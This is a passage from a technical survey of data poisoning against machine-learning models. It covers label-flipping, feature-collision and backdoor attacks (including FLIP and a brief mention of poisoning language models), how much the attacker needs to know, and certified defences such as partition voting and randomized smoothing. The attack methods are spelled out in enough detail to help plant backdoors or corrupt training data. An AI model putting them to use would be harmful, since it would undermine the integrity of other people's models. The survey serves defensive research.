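$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$
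3. The labels at this stage are soft, meaning that they spread probability over several classes. The attacker flips the examples where a wrong class beats the correct one by the widest margin.

Flipping a label is all or nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. Soft labels avoid this problem, and comparing single training steps avoids differentiating through the whole training run. If the two steps matched perfectly everywhere, a model trained on the soft labels would end up the same as the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding to hard labels makes it worse, but the backdoor survives.

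The experiments covered three image datasets and several network architectures, and each result was averaged over ten runs. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, optimiser and training data. Preparing the attack took a lot of computation, because it involved training 50 expert models for 20 passes each. Based on later tests, Jha and colleagues recommended training one expert for one pass as a rule of thumb.

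FLIP, which alters only labels, failed with just one kind of trigger, a mark that changes three pixels. It worked with faint waves across the whole image and with small patches in all four corners. The three-pixel mark probably failed because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs vary together, so relabelling photographs can't easily teach a network to respond to three pixels alone. An attacker who controls features can use any trigger by adding it to the training images, but a label-only attacker depends on what the clean images already contain.

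Jha and colleagues also attacked knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model trains on clean images using the predictions of a "teacher" model as labels. Practitioners had treated this as a defence against backdoors. A teacher with a conventional backdoor responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time, but its student did so only 0.2% of the time, because the teacher's predictions on clean images contained almost no information about the trigger. The student's accuracy on clean images was 92.54%. When Jha and colleagues used soft labels from the second step of FLIP as the teacher's predictions, the student acquired the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to round these labels, so the attack achieves a better balance between a reliable trigger and high clean accuracy.

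### Altered images with correct labels

An attacker who controls the labels can target a chosen image just by adding near-copies of it with the wrong label to the training data. Koh and colleagues describe targeted attacks on neural networks as easier than indiscriminate ones, because they change the model's predictions on only a few inputs. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel the copies, so they need an image that a person would recognize as one thing but the model would classify as another.

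Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) found a way to make one in *Poison Frogs!*, using a technique called feature collision. Let $t$ be the image that the model should misread and $b$ an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants it assigned to. The network's last layer doesn't see pixels but a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that the earlier layers compute from them. The attacker minimises

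$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the features that the last layer receives from the poisoned image close to those of $t$. The second keeps the image looking like $b$, and the weight β sets the balance between the two. Anyone who checks the image sees $b$ with its correct label, but a model that trains its last layer on it learns to give that label to inputs with features like those of $t$.

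The collision is easier to achieve in high dimensions. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\phi$ is a single number, the sum of the pixels each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1. If the values for $b$ and $t$ differ by 3 and β is 1, the best poisoned image closes 97% of the gap while changing each pixel by less than 0.01, which is too little for anyone to notice. A real network's $\phi$ has many dimensions and isn't linear, so the attacker has to minimise the expression step by step, but small changes across thousands of pixels can add up there too.

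The attack is most reliable if the victim keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one, as people often do when adapting an existing network to a new task. If the whole network trains, $\phi$ can change and separate the poisoned image from $t$ again, so the attacker needs more poison. Koh and colleagues cite the paper for an attack that used 50 poisoned images to change the answer on one test image. Later attacks do not rely on a fixed $\phi$. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) matches gradients by making small changes to correctly labelled images, so that training on them changes the network as training on a mislabelled copy of $t$ would. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this approach as stealthy and effective for targeted attacks, and note that Geiping and colleagues also ran it without knowledge of the victim's model.

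Koh and colleagues point out that a poisoned example with a correct label may fool an expert but still be an outlier that a statistical filter could catch, for instance because it lies far from the centre of its class. Their own poisoned emails can pass such filters but would not necessarily fool a human reader. A defender who uses only one type of check may therefore miss attacks that the other would catch.

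A clean-label attacker only has to submit content for the victim to label, but can alter each genuine image only slightly and can't choose its label. Because of these limits, the attacks in this group are likely to target only a few chosen inputs, unless the attacker can alter a very large share of the data.

### Making a whole dataset useless

If almost every training image has altered features, correct labels no longer protect a model's overall accuracy. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed using this as a protection in *Unlearnable Examples*. People who publish photographs could add faint noise to them first, so that anyone who trained a model on the pictures without permission would get a bad one. The noise $\delta_i$ for each image solves

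$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

with a cap on its size. Poisoning usually tries to raise a loss, and here both steps lower one. The noise makes every training image so easy to label that the network learns to read the noise and ignores what the picture shows. New images come without the noise, and the network fails on them.

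In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the labels correct but added noise to each picture so that an existing network would misclassify it as another class. A new network trained on these pictures learns to connect features of that other class with the original label, and then misclassifies clean pictures.

A model with two features shows why this works only when nearly all the data have the noise. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The first feature equals $y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that uses it alone is wrong 15.9% of the time. The second feature is meaningless, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. In a share $q$ of the training examples, someone adds $0.2\,y$ to it. A least-squares classifier then gives the second feature a weight, relative to the first, of

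$$\frac{0.2\,q}{0.0004 + 0.04\,q(1-q)}$$

The numerator is the average signal that the second feature carries about the label, and the denominator is its variance within each class. On clean test data, this gives:

| Share of training examples altered | Relative weight of the second feature | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 3% | 3.8 | 15.9% |
| 50% | 9.6 | 16.3% |
| 80% | 24 | 18% |
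| 95% | 83 | 30% |
| 99% | 249 | 42% |
| 100% | 500 | 46% |

When every example has the added signal, the second feature predicts the label almost perfectly and the classifier relies on it. If even a few per cent of the examples are clean, the classifier's weight on that feature falls sharply, because the feature carries no signal in those examples. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real networks, where the protection weakened quickly once part of the training set was clean. At a budget of 3%, this kind of noise would have almost no effect.

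The experiments therefore reveal little about how much damage an attacker could do by altering only a few examples. Someone with access to every example could also ruin the model by assigning random labels. Keeping the labels correct helps hide the attack, since the dataset still looks sound to anyone who checks it. It also suits the people Huang and colleagues had in mind, who can edit their own photographs but can't control how a stranger labels them. One person rarely controls a whole training set, though in a face dataset a person's photographs may make up an entire class.

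### Which results can be compared

| Attacker controls | Goal | Budget | Knowledge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labels (Koh and colleagues) | indiscriminate | ρ = 3% | model, filter, training and test data | error on Enron up 2 points |
| both (Koh and colleagues) | indiscriminate | ρ = 3% | model, filters, training and test data | error on Enron up 15 to 20 points |
| labels (Lu and colleagues) | indiscriminate | ρ = 3% | none, fixed rule | ResNet-18 loses 0.16 points |
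| features (Lu and colleagues) | indiscriminate | ρ = 3% | model and training data | ResNet-18 loses 5.54 points |
| labels (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi) | indiscriminate | η = 5%, new flips each round | current model and data | accuracy falls by 10% to 19% |
| both (Bouaziz and colleagues) | indiscriminate | η = 1%, new images each step | current model, similar data | training fails in three of four runs without Adam |
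| labels (Jha and colleagues) | backdoor | η = 2% | architecture, optimiser and data | trigger works on 99.4% of images |
| features (Shafahi and colleagues) | targeted | up to 50 images | network that computes $\phi$ | one test image misread |
| features (Huang and colleagues, Fowl and colleagues) | indiscriminate | all or nearly all examples | similar network and own data | model fails on clean images |

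Koh and colleagues' two rows are the best matched, since they use the same dataset, model and budget, and the remaining differences favour the label attacker. Lu and colleagues' rows also share a model and a budget, but only the features-only attacker optimised its poison. The attackers in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's work and in Bouaziz and colleagues' work both have repeated access to the model. Comparing them can suggest which attacker is stronger, but not by how much.

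The backdoor, targeted and unlearnable-data experiments measure success in different ways, so a 99.4% success rate for a trigger can't be compared with a 20-point rise in overall error. None of them compares label-only, features-only and combined attackers with the same network, budget and knowledge, and an equally thorough search for each.

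## How much must the attacker know about the learning algorithm?

The attackers in most of these experiments knew a great deal about their victim, and the 2016 survey that introduced the term "input manipulation" assumed that they would. But knowledge is separate from control. An attacker who can rewrite every feature may still be guessing how the victim trains. Four kinds of knowledge matter:

- **The learning algorithm and its settings**, such as the type of model, the loss, the strength of the regulariser and any filter.
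- **The feature representation**, meaning how the victim turns an email or an app into numbers.
- **The training data**, either the clean examples themselves or similar ones from the same distribution.
- **The random choices in training**, such as a network's starting parameters and the order of the examples.

Researchers call an attacker with full knowledge "white-box" and one with little knowledge "black-box", but they disagree about what a black-box attacker knows. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), the black-box attacker has the victim's entire clean training set and lacks only knowledge of the model and the training procedure. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), the black-box attacker doesn't know the data, the model or the task. The black-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) is between these two, and knows the feature representation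 but not the training data or the type of model.

### Why studies assume a well-informed attacker

An attacker can always ignore information, so the best attack with more knowledge does at least as much damage as the best attack with less. Any proven limit on the damage a fully informed attacker can do therefore also applies to attackers who know less. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training procedure, the clean training data and the test set. They justify this by the principle of "security by design", which is that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. They also point out that some attackers do know the test set. For example, someone who wants a fake-news detector to trust every page from one website has chosen the test inputs themselves.

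Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues argue in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) that overestimating the attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the real threat. They describe a commercial malware detector whose architecture is public but whose training data come privately from customers' machines. Some of its features, such as the system calls a program makes, are easy to guess, while others, such as reputation scores, are undisclosed. An attacker on such a system would have partial knowledge of it, which neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes.

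Researchers who assume a worst-case attacker may still doubt that an attack is realistic. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* assumes white-box attackers because it studies a defence, which shortens long gradients and adds noise to them. The defence did little against the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which the paper calls "strong, yet unrealistic".

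### Guessing the wrong settings

Koh and colleagues tested how much their three attacks on the Enron spam data depended on knowing the defender's settings. They computed the poison for a support vector machine with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's strength from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the sphere filter, the min-max attack still caused 22% error at λ = 0.009, close to its result when the attacker knew the correct strength. The error from the influence attack fell below 10%.

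Two further tests changed how the defender trained the model. In one, the defender made a single pass of gradient descent over the data instead of training to the optimum. In the other, it used logistic regression's loss instead of the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the five filters. The fifth, the loss filter, removes the points that the model fits worst, and it now prevented much of the damage.

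The loss filter is sensitive to wrong guesses because it depends on the trained model. Take a poisoned email with a score of −2 for its assigned label under the clean model and 1 under the decoy model that the attacker is aiming for. Its hinge loss is 3 under the first and 0 under the second, so it passes the filter if training ends at the decoy. If a wrong guess about the settings means that training moves the parameters only 60% of the way there, the email scores

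$$0.4\times(-2) + 0.6\times 1 = -0.2$$

and has a loss of 1.2, which may well put it among the 5% of points that the filter discards. The sphere filter measures only where the email lies, so the same mistake doesn't affect it.

Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers who are unsure of the learning algorithm choose poisoned points that fit the decoy model by a comfortable margin. They also suggest assuming a weaker regulariser than the defender is likely to use. Their tests changed only one setting at a time, and the attacker still knew the features, the clean data and the test set.

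### Attacking a stand-in model

An attacker who can't see the victim's model can train a surrogate model on similar data, compute poison against that, and hope that the poison also harms the victim. Demontis and colleagues worked out when this should succeed. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the features of a poisoned point, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who moves the point a small distance $r$ along $\hat g$ raises the victim's loss by about

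$$r\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert} = r\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the victim's model would move along $g$ itself and gain $r\lVert g\rVert$. With an angle of 30 degrees, the uninformed attacker therefore keeps 87% of the effect, and with 60 degrees half of it. The length of $g$ depends only on the victim, so some models are easier to harm whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

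Demontis and colleagues tested how well poison crafted against a surrogate model transfers to the victim's model. They used images of the digits 8 and 9, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones (20% of the training set), and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. The surrogates were support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers (which fit the labels by regularised least squares). The poison transferred best when the surrogate had about the same level of regularisation as the victim, with some exceptions among strongly regularised linear surrogates. An attacker may be able to estimate the victim's level with techniques that the paper cites.

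In some cases, poison made for a surrogate did more damage than poison made for the victim. Gradient ascent on a smoother surrogate can get past a poor local maximum, such as the one at $x = -0.5$ in the least-squares example. White-box experiments therefore don't give an upper limit on the damage, although they are often said to.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, largely withstood the poisoned data. Neural networks did too when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these flexible models can fit a few odd images without changing their predictions for the others. But they did not test a white-box attack on either kind of model, so a better-informed attacker might have done more harm.

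Demontis and colleagues found that, on the digits, poisoning did less damage to strongly regularised models than to weakly regularised ones of the same type. This seems to contradict Koh and colleagues, who found that stronger regularisation generally raised the error on Enron with the sphere filter in place. However, Demontis and colleagues recomputed the poison for each model, while Koh and colleagues kept it fixed and changed only the defender's regulariser. The datasets, budgets and filters also differed, so a defender can't take either result as a general rule.

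### Hidden features

In both studies, the attacker knew the victim's features. Suciu and colleagues also hid some features from the attacker. Their FAIL framework describes what the attacker knows about the features (F), the algorithm (A) and the training examples, or instances (I). It also describes the attacker's leverage (L), the set of features the attacker can change.

StingRay is a targeted clean-label attack. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, the attacker takes harmless apps that resemble it and adds ten of the malicious app's features to each, such as permissions it requests. The altered apps stay harmless, but the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. The detector was a linear support vector machine with 545,333 features, and the attacker could add up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set.

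The table gives the share of 1,717 attacks that worked on the attacker's surrogate, and the share that worked on the victim if the attacker launched only those.

| What the attacker lacks | Works on the surrogate | Works on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 50% |
| the victim's training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| the settings of the support vector machine | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
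| all the training examples, but has 43,865 similar ones | 36% | 29% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |

Hiding features protected the detector far better than hiding the algorithm or the data. It also misled the attacker, who saw most attacks succeed on the surrogate. A surrogate with fewer features is easier to fool because it lacks the hidden features that the detector can use to recognise the malicious app.

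Secrecy made little difference in attacks on a neural network that classified small photographs. A fully informed attacker succeeded on 70 of 100 targets, and attackers who lacked some of the pixels, the exact architecture or part of the data succeeded on 62 to 71. The hidden pixels formed a frame around the edge of the picture, where there is usually less to identify the object, so hiding them hindered the attacker less than hiding central pixels would have.

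The same experiment shows how much random choices in training can matter. The fully informed attacker's own copy of the network misclassified 78 of the 100 targets, eight more than the victim's network. The two networks had the same architecture and data but were trained on the examples in different orders. This uncertainty disappears when a learner fully minimises a strictly convex loss, because training then ends at the same parameters whatever the order.

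Leverage, which concerns an attacker's control rather than knowledge, also clearly affected the malware detector. Restricting an attacker with full knowledge to changing the features in an app's manifest file, about 40% of the total, reduced the success rate from 50% to 32%. A defender can therefore draw features from several unrelated sources so that no single outsider can change them all.

Tests with surrogates may still overstate what an attacker can do with limited knowledge. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that supposedly black-box attacks on finished models often relied on information a black-box attacker would not have, such as the victim's training dataset or number of classes, which made the attacks look more transferable than they were. Their study covers evasion, but poisoning experiments are open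 to the same criticism when the surrogate's data come from the same collection as the victim's. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a poisoning attack on language models that works regardless of which model the victim trains.

### Knowing the distribution but not the sample

How much does it help to see the actual training examples, if the attacker already knows the algorithm and the distribution? Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, gave the first proof that it can help a great deal. They studied LASSO, a form of linear regression that picks out the relevant features. It minimises

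$$\frac12\sum_i\big(y_i-\theta^\top x_i\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

LASSO's penalty term sets many parameters to exactly zero, and LASSO selects the features whose parameters are not zero. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a study of patients to link a disease to the wrong factor so that the company can sell a drug.

The attacker adds $k$ rows of limited size and succeeds if LASSO then selects a different set of features. A data-oblivious attacker must write these rows before the clean sample is drawn, while a data-aware attacker sees the sample first. Deng and colleagues proved that for some Gaussian data, a data-aware attacker is much stronger than the best possible data-oblivious one.

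A simplified example shows where such an advantage can come from. LASSO leaves feature $j$ out as long as

$$\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,e_i\Big|\le\lambda$$

where $e_i$ is the part of $y_i$ that the model doesn't explain. Call this sum the feature's score. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and 1,000 irrelevant features, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 100, and set λ to 400. Each poisoned row can raise one score by 1.

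Among 1,000 chance scores, the one furthest from zero is typically about 340 away. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature and push its score over the threshold with about 60 rows. An attacker who has to pick a feature blindly succeeds only about 0.03% of the time with 60 rows, and needs 400 to succeed half the time.

In experiments, attackers who knew part of the data did better the more they knew. But on some datasets, knowing 20% of the examples gave hardly any advantage over knowing none. Deng and colleagues see this as a new reason to keep training data private, for example by training on encrypted contributions from several parties. They distinguish this from keeping a system's workings secret, because their attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution. Only the random draw of the sample is secret, like a key in cryptography.

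### A larger sample removes most of the advantage

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. They call an attacker oblivious if it corrupts the distribution before the learner samples from it, and adaptive if it sees the clean sample and then corrupts that.

For some learners, an adaptive attacker is much more powerful than an oblivious one. One example is a learner that tosses a fair coin many times and answers "yes" only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adaptive attacker, who sees the tosses, can control the answer by adding a few heads, while an oblivious one can barely change the 1% chance of a "yes". Blanc and colleagues asked whether one can always modify such a learner so that seeing the sample no longer helps the attacker.

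Statistical query algorithms need no modification, because an attacker who sees the sample can't shift the averages these algorithms rely on much further than one who corrupts the distribution in advance. Blanc and colleagues knew of no algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise that couldn't be written as a statistical query algorithm.

They also proved that a modification exists for every learner if the attacker can only add examples. The modified learner collects a larger sample and, after the attacker corrupts it, trains on a random subset of the original size. The attacker sees the larger sample but can't know which examples the learner will pick.

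In the LASSO example, suppose the learner collects a million rows and the attacker adds 6,000 poisoned ones, the same proportion as before. The learner then picks about 10,000 rows at random, of which about 60 are poisoned. The irrelevant feature with the most extreme score in the full data scores about 3,400 there, but averages only 34 in a subset of this size. The 60 poisoned rows raise that average to 94, about three standard deviations below the threshold of 400. The attacker's chance of success falls from about one half to 0.1%.

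The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues compare the attackers against a fixed algorithm that trains on everything it receives, while Blanc and colleagues let the learner collect more data and discard most of it. Blanc and colleagues point out that Deng and colleagues' LASSO method would succeed against the data-aware attacker if it trained on a random subset in this way.

The amount of extra data required grows with the number of bits needed to describe one example, and Blanc and colleagues proved that some learners can't avoid this. For small colour photographs and a subset of 10,000, their lower bound is more than 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends the equivalence to all the usual kinds of corruption, including nasty noise, where the attacker replaces examples. But it cites a proof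 that testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution takes polynomially more samples against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. A learner with a fixed amount of data can therefore still benefit from keeping that data secret.

All these results assume that even the oblivious attacker knows the distribution and the algorithm, so they don't show how much a victim gains by hiding either.

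### Do label-only attackers need to know less?

Attackers who change only labels need to know less about the feature representation than attackers who also change features. An annotator who marks a malicious app as harmless doesn't have to know which of its properties the detector measures, because the wrong label applies to all of them. The StingRay attacker had to create suitable features, and did badly when it didn't know some of the features.

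An attacker who can't set labels must also predict which label each altered item will get. Suciu and colleagues tested whether such labels are predictable by submitting 11,847 altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs. VirusTotal had classified all the original apps as harmless, and it classified 89% of the altered versions the same way.

Attackers who can change only labels have no such advantage with the algorithm or the data. Random flips require no knowledge of either, but they do little harm when the attacker can change only a few labels. The more damaging methods relied on detailed knowledge of the victim's model and data, as in the label-flip attack that Koh and colleagues tested and in Jha and colleagues' main backdoor experiments.

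An attacker who can't see the victim's training data or parameters can partly make up for this with similar data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) targeted groups of similar inputs rather than single ones. Its attacker had only a separate dataset from the same distribution and, in most tests, knowledge of the architecture. One version of the attack adds examples with flipped labels, and it works on images, text and tables. For continuous data such as images, optimising the features as well made the attack stronger. In one test on CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images raised the error on the chosen group to 74%.

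Attackers who control both features and labels can also plant a backdoor with very little knowledge. Koh and colleagues cite two attacks from 2017 that didn't require knowing the victim's model. In one, the attacker knew nothing about the training set either and used images from an outside source.

For an indiscriminate attack, a wrong guess about the learner can weaken feature editing more than label flipping. Suppose the learner in the least-squares example rejects every input beyond 50, and the attacker doesn't know this. The poisoned point at $x = 100$ then has no effect, while a flipped label still works. But a more cautious attacker who stops at $x = 10$ passes the same check and still does far more damage than the flipped label.

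## What can be guaranteed about a model trained on poisoned data?

A certificate covers every attack within a stated budget, so it holds however much the attacker knows. Steinhardt and colleagues derived a limit on a linear model's average loss when it is trained on filtered data. Most later certificates cover single predictions instead, guaranteeing that the model would have given the same answer to a particular input if nobody had altered the training data.

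### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example by showing it to only one of many models. Their method, DPA for short, has three steps:

1. The defender computes a number from each example, called its hash, which decides which of $k$ parts the example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
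2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. All $k$ models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a list, an attacker could insert one at the top and move all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the images within each part and fix the random seed.

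Adding or deleting one example changes one part, and so affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the prediction therefore survives any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

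Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 140 votes for "deer", 80 for "horse" and 30 for other classes, and that "deer" wins ties. The gap is 60, so the certificate covers 30 additions or deletions. If 30 votes switched from "deer" to "horse", the two would tie at 110 and "deer" would still win, but a 31st switch could change the answer.

An attacker who rewrites an existing image does more damage than one who flips its label. An image with a pixel sum of 10,437 is in part 187, but changing its pixels may move it to part 12. Part 187 then loses a clean image and part 12 gains a poisoned one, so two models may switch their votes. Flipping a label leaves the pixel sum unchanged, so the image stays in its part and affects only one model. The prediction in the example is therefore safe against 30 flipped labels but only 15 rewritten images.

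### What clean features are worth

An attacker who controls features harms the defender more by making them untrustworthy than through this factor of two. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust all the features. Levine and Feizi's label-only version, SS-DPA, therefore learns a general representation of the images from the entire training set without using any labels. Each of the $k$ models then needs only the labels in its own part of the training set to learn which representation goes with which class.

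The table gives the largest budget at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. A replaced image counts as two changes, so each budget in the second column is half the one in the first, rounded down.

| Dataset | Images added or deleted | Images replaced | Labels flipped | Accuracy without attack, DPA | Accuracy without attack, SS-DPA |
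|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 509 | 254 | 645 | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 9 | 4 | 392 | 70.2% | 89.0% |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 20 | 10 | 176 | 89.2% | 95.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender can tolerate about 100 times as many flipped labels as replaced images. The number of models explains most of this difference. A vote among $k$ models can withstand at most about $k/2$ changes, so a large certificate needs many models, which leaves each with little training data. With 1,000 models, each has 50 photographs. Models trained only on those 50 were right 23% of the time, and even their combined vote classified fewer than half of the test images correctly. Models that started from the shared representation were right 76% of the time. On MNIST, where the images are digits and easier to classify, 3,000 models with 20 images each were right only half the time individually,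 but their vote was right 93% of the time.

The shared representation is also why the label-only certificate fails once the attacker can edit a single image. All the models depend on that representation, so one altered image could affect every vote. But DPA's proof holds for any repeatable training method. A defender with a representation learned from images the attacker can't reach could use it inside DPA and recover much of the loss, although a replaced image would still count as two changes.

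To defend against label-only poisoning on MNIST-1-7, Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using the labels, then used a vote over all 13,007 labels to decide which cluster was which digit. The classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and none of those predictions would change if an attacker flipped 5,952 labels. That is 45.8% of the dataset, close to the 50% at which the labels can lose all their information. The guarantee might not hold against an attacker who could edit the images, since those edits could change the clusters.

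The defender can compute a DPA certificate from data that may already contain poison. The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by at most $r$ examples, so it doesn't matter which one is clean. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit, in contrast, requires clean data.

DPA reduces accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 figures show, and requires more computation. The 3,000 MNIST models took about a quarter of a minute each on one graphics processor, or 13 to 14 hours in total, though a defender can train them in parallel. Every later prediction requires running all of them. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the original prediction was right, and half of the test images have a smaller certificate than the table gives, or none. On the other hand, the figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of poison for each test image. An attacker who has to spoil many predictions with a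 single set may need a larger one.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens these certificates by using each training example to train several models. A poisoned example can therefore affect more models, but the defender knows in advance which ones it can affect together, and can rule out some of the combinations that DPA must allow for.

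Further improvement may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs $m$ clean examples for a task, then the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate among $N$ is at most on the order of $N/m$. DPA would then be optimal up to a constant factor, provided it used that learner for each part. The conjecture fits the CIFAR-10 results. Models that used the shared representation needed only 50 labels to be useful, so $N/m$ was 1,000, compared with 50 for models without it, which needed about 1,000 images each.

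### Voting over random label flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, hide the attacker's flips among random ones. Imagine that the defender retrains a two-class model many times, each time flipping every training label with probability $q$, and goes with the majority answer. If the attacker has changed a few labels, the random flips produce almost the same mixture of training sets as before, so a clear majority can't turn into a minority. With $p$ for the share of retrained models that agree with the majority, the answer survives $r$ flipped labels if

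$$r \;\le\; \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If 99% of the retrained models agree, this certifies 19 flips at $q$ = 40% but none at $q$ = 10%. More noise (a higher $q$) hides the attacker's changes better, but it also makes the retrained models worse and less likely to agree. At $q$ = 10%, certifying 100 flips would require fewer than one model in about $10^{153}$ to disagree.

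Nobody could confirm such a number by retraining models. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by using least squares, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i$$

With labels of 0 and 1, the model predicts 1 if the weighted sum of the training labels is at least one half. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features of the training examples and the new input, so changing the labels doesn't affect them. Random label flips make the terms of the sum independent random variables, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of one half. The defender trains no extra models, and the certificate doesn't rely on sampling.

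The method needs good features because the classifier trained on them must be linear. For Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from a network that had not been trained on images of either animal. They could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels for each one. With the same number of flips, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 81.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips, less than half the number SS-DPA later tolerated at that accuracy. Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy moderately on MNIST-1-7, from 99.1% to 94.5%.

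Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof doesn't show that their defence covers clean-label attacks, though they suggest it does. They argue that altering an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to giving it the wrong label. But the proof assumes that the features stay fixed, and editing an image can change the weight $\alpha_i$ of every label in the sum.

### Following every possible training run

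Both of these methods replace the learner with one that is easier to certify. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse ordinary gradient descent. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, such that no permitted attack can push the parameter outside them. Both limits start at the parameter's known initial value. At each training step, the method then does the following:

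1. For every example in the batch, it computes the range of gradients that are possible given the current limits on the parameters.
2. It computes a second, wider range for the case that the attacker has altered the example.
3. For each parameter, it assumes that the attacker altered the $n$ examples where this makes the most difference.
4. It moves the lower limit by the worst possible step downwards and the upper limit by the worst possible step upwards.

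After training, a prediction is certified if every model within the limits gives the same answer.

The line $y = \theta x$ shows what the first step looks like. Take a batch of 100 points with $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and $y = x$, half the squared error as the loss, a starting slope of 0 and a step size of 0.1. Without an attack, the slope moves to 0.1. Now the attacker may alter one point:

| Permitted change to one point | Possible slopes after one step |
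|---|---|
| $x$ moves by at most 0.1 | 0.0999 to 0.1001 |
| $y$ changes sign | 0.098 to 0.1 |
| both | 0.0979 to 0.1001 |
| any other point takes its place | unlimited |
| the same, but no gradient counts for more than 2 | 0.097 to 0.101 |

An attacker who can set features to any value can produce a gradient of any size, so AGT can certify against this attacker only if the learner clips its gradients. Clipping changes the training procedure and can lower accuracy. If the features may move only slightly, a flipped label is much more harmful than an edited input. Sosnin and colleagues found the same for a small two-class network, where five flipped labels per batch widened the limits about as much as 200 slightly moved points. In regression, with equal caps on changes to features and labels, they found that changes to features were more dangerous.

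This method's limits become too loose as training continues. In ordinary training on the line, a slope that is too high produces a gradient that brings it back down, so early disturbances fade. AGT doesn't account for this, because it combines the lowest slope with the gradient of the highest one. In the example, this widens the gap between the limits by 10% per step, when the true gap would shrink by 10%. With one flipped label in every batch, the computed range after 20 steps is still narrow, from 0.81 to 0.93. After 50 steps it is 2.3 wide and includes negative slopes, so it certifies nothing, although the slopes that are actually possible span a range of only 0.02. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than people normally use.

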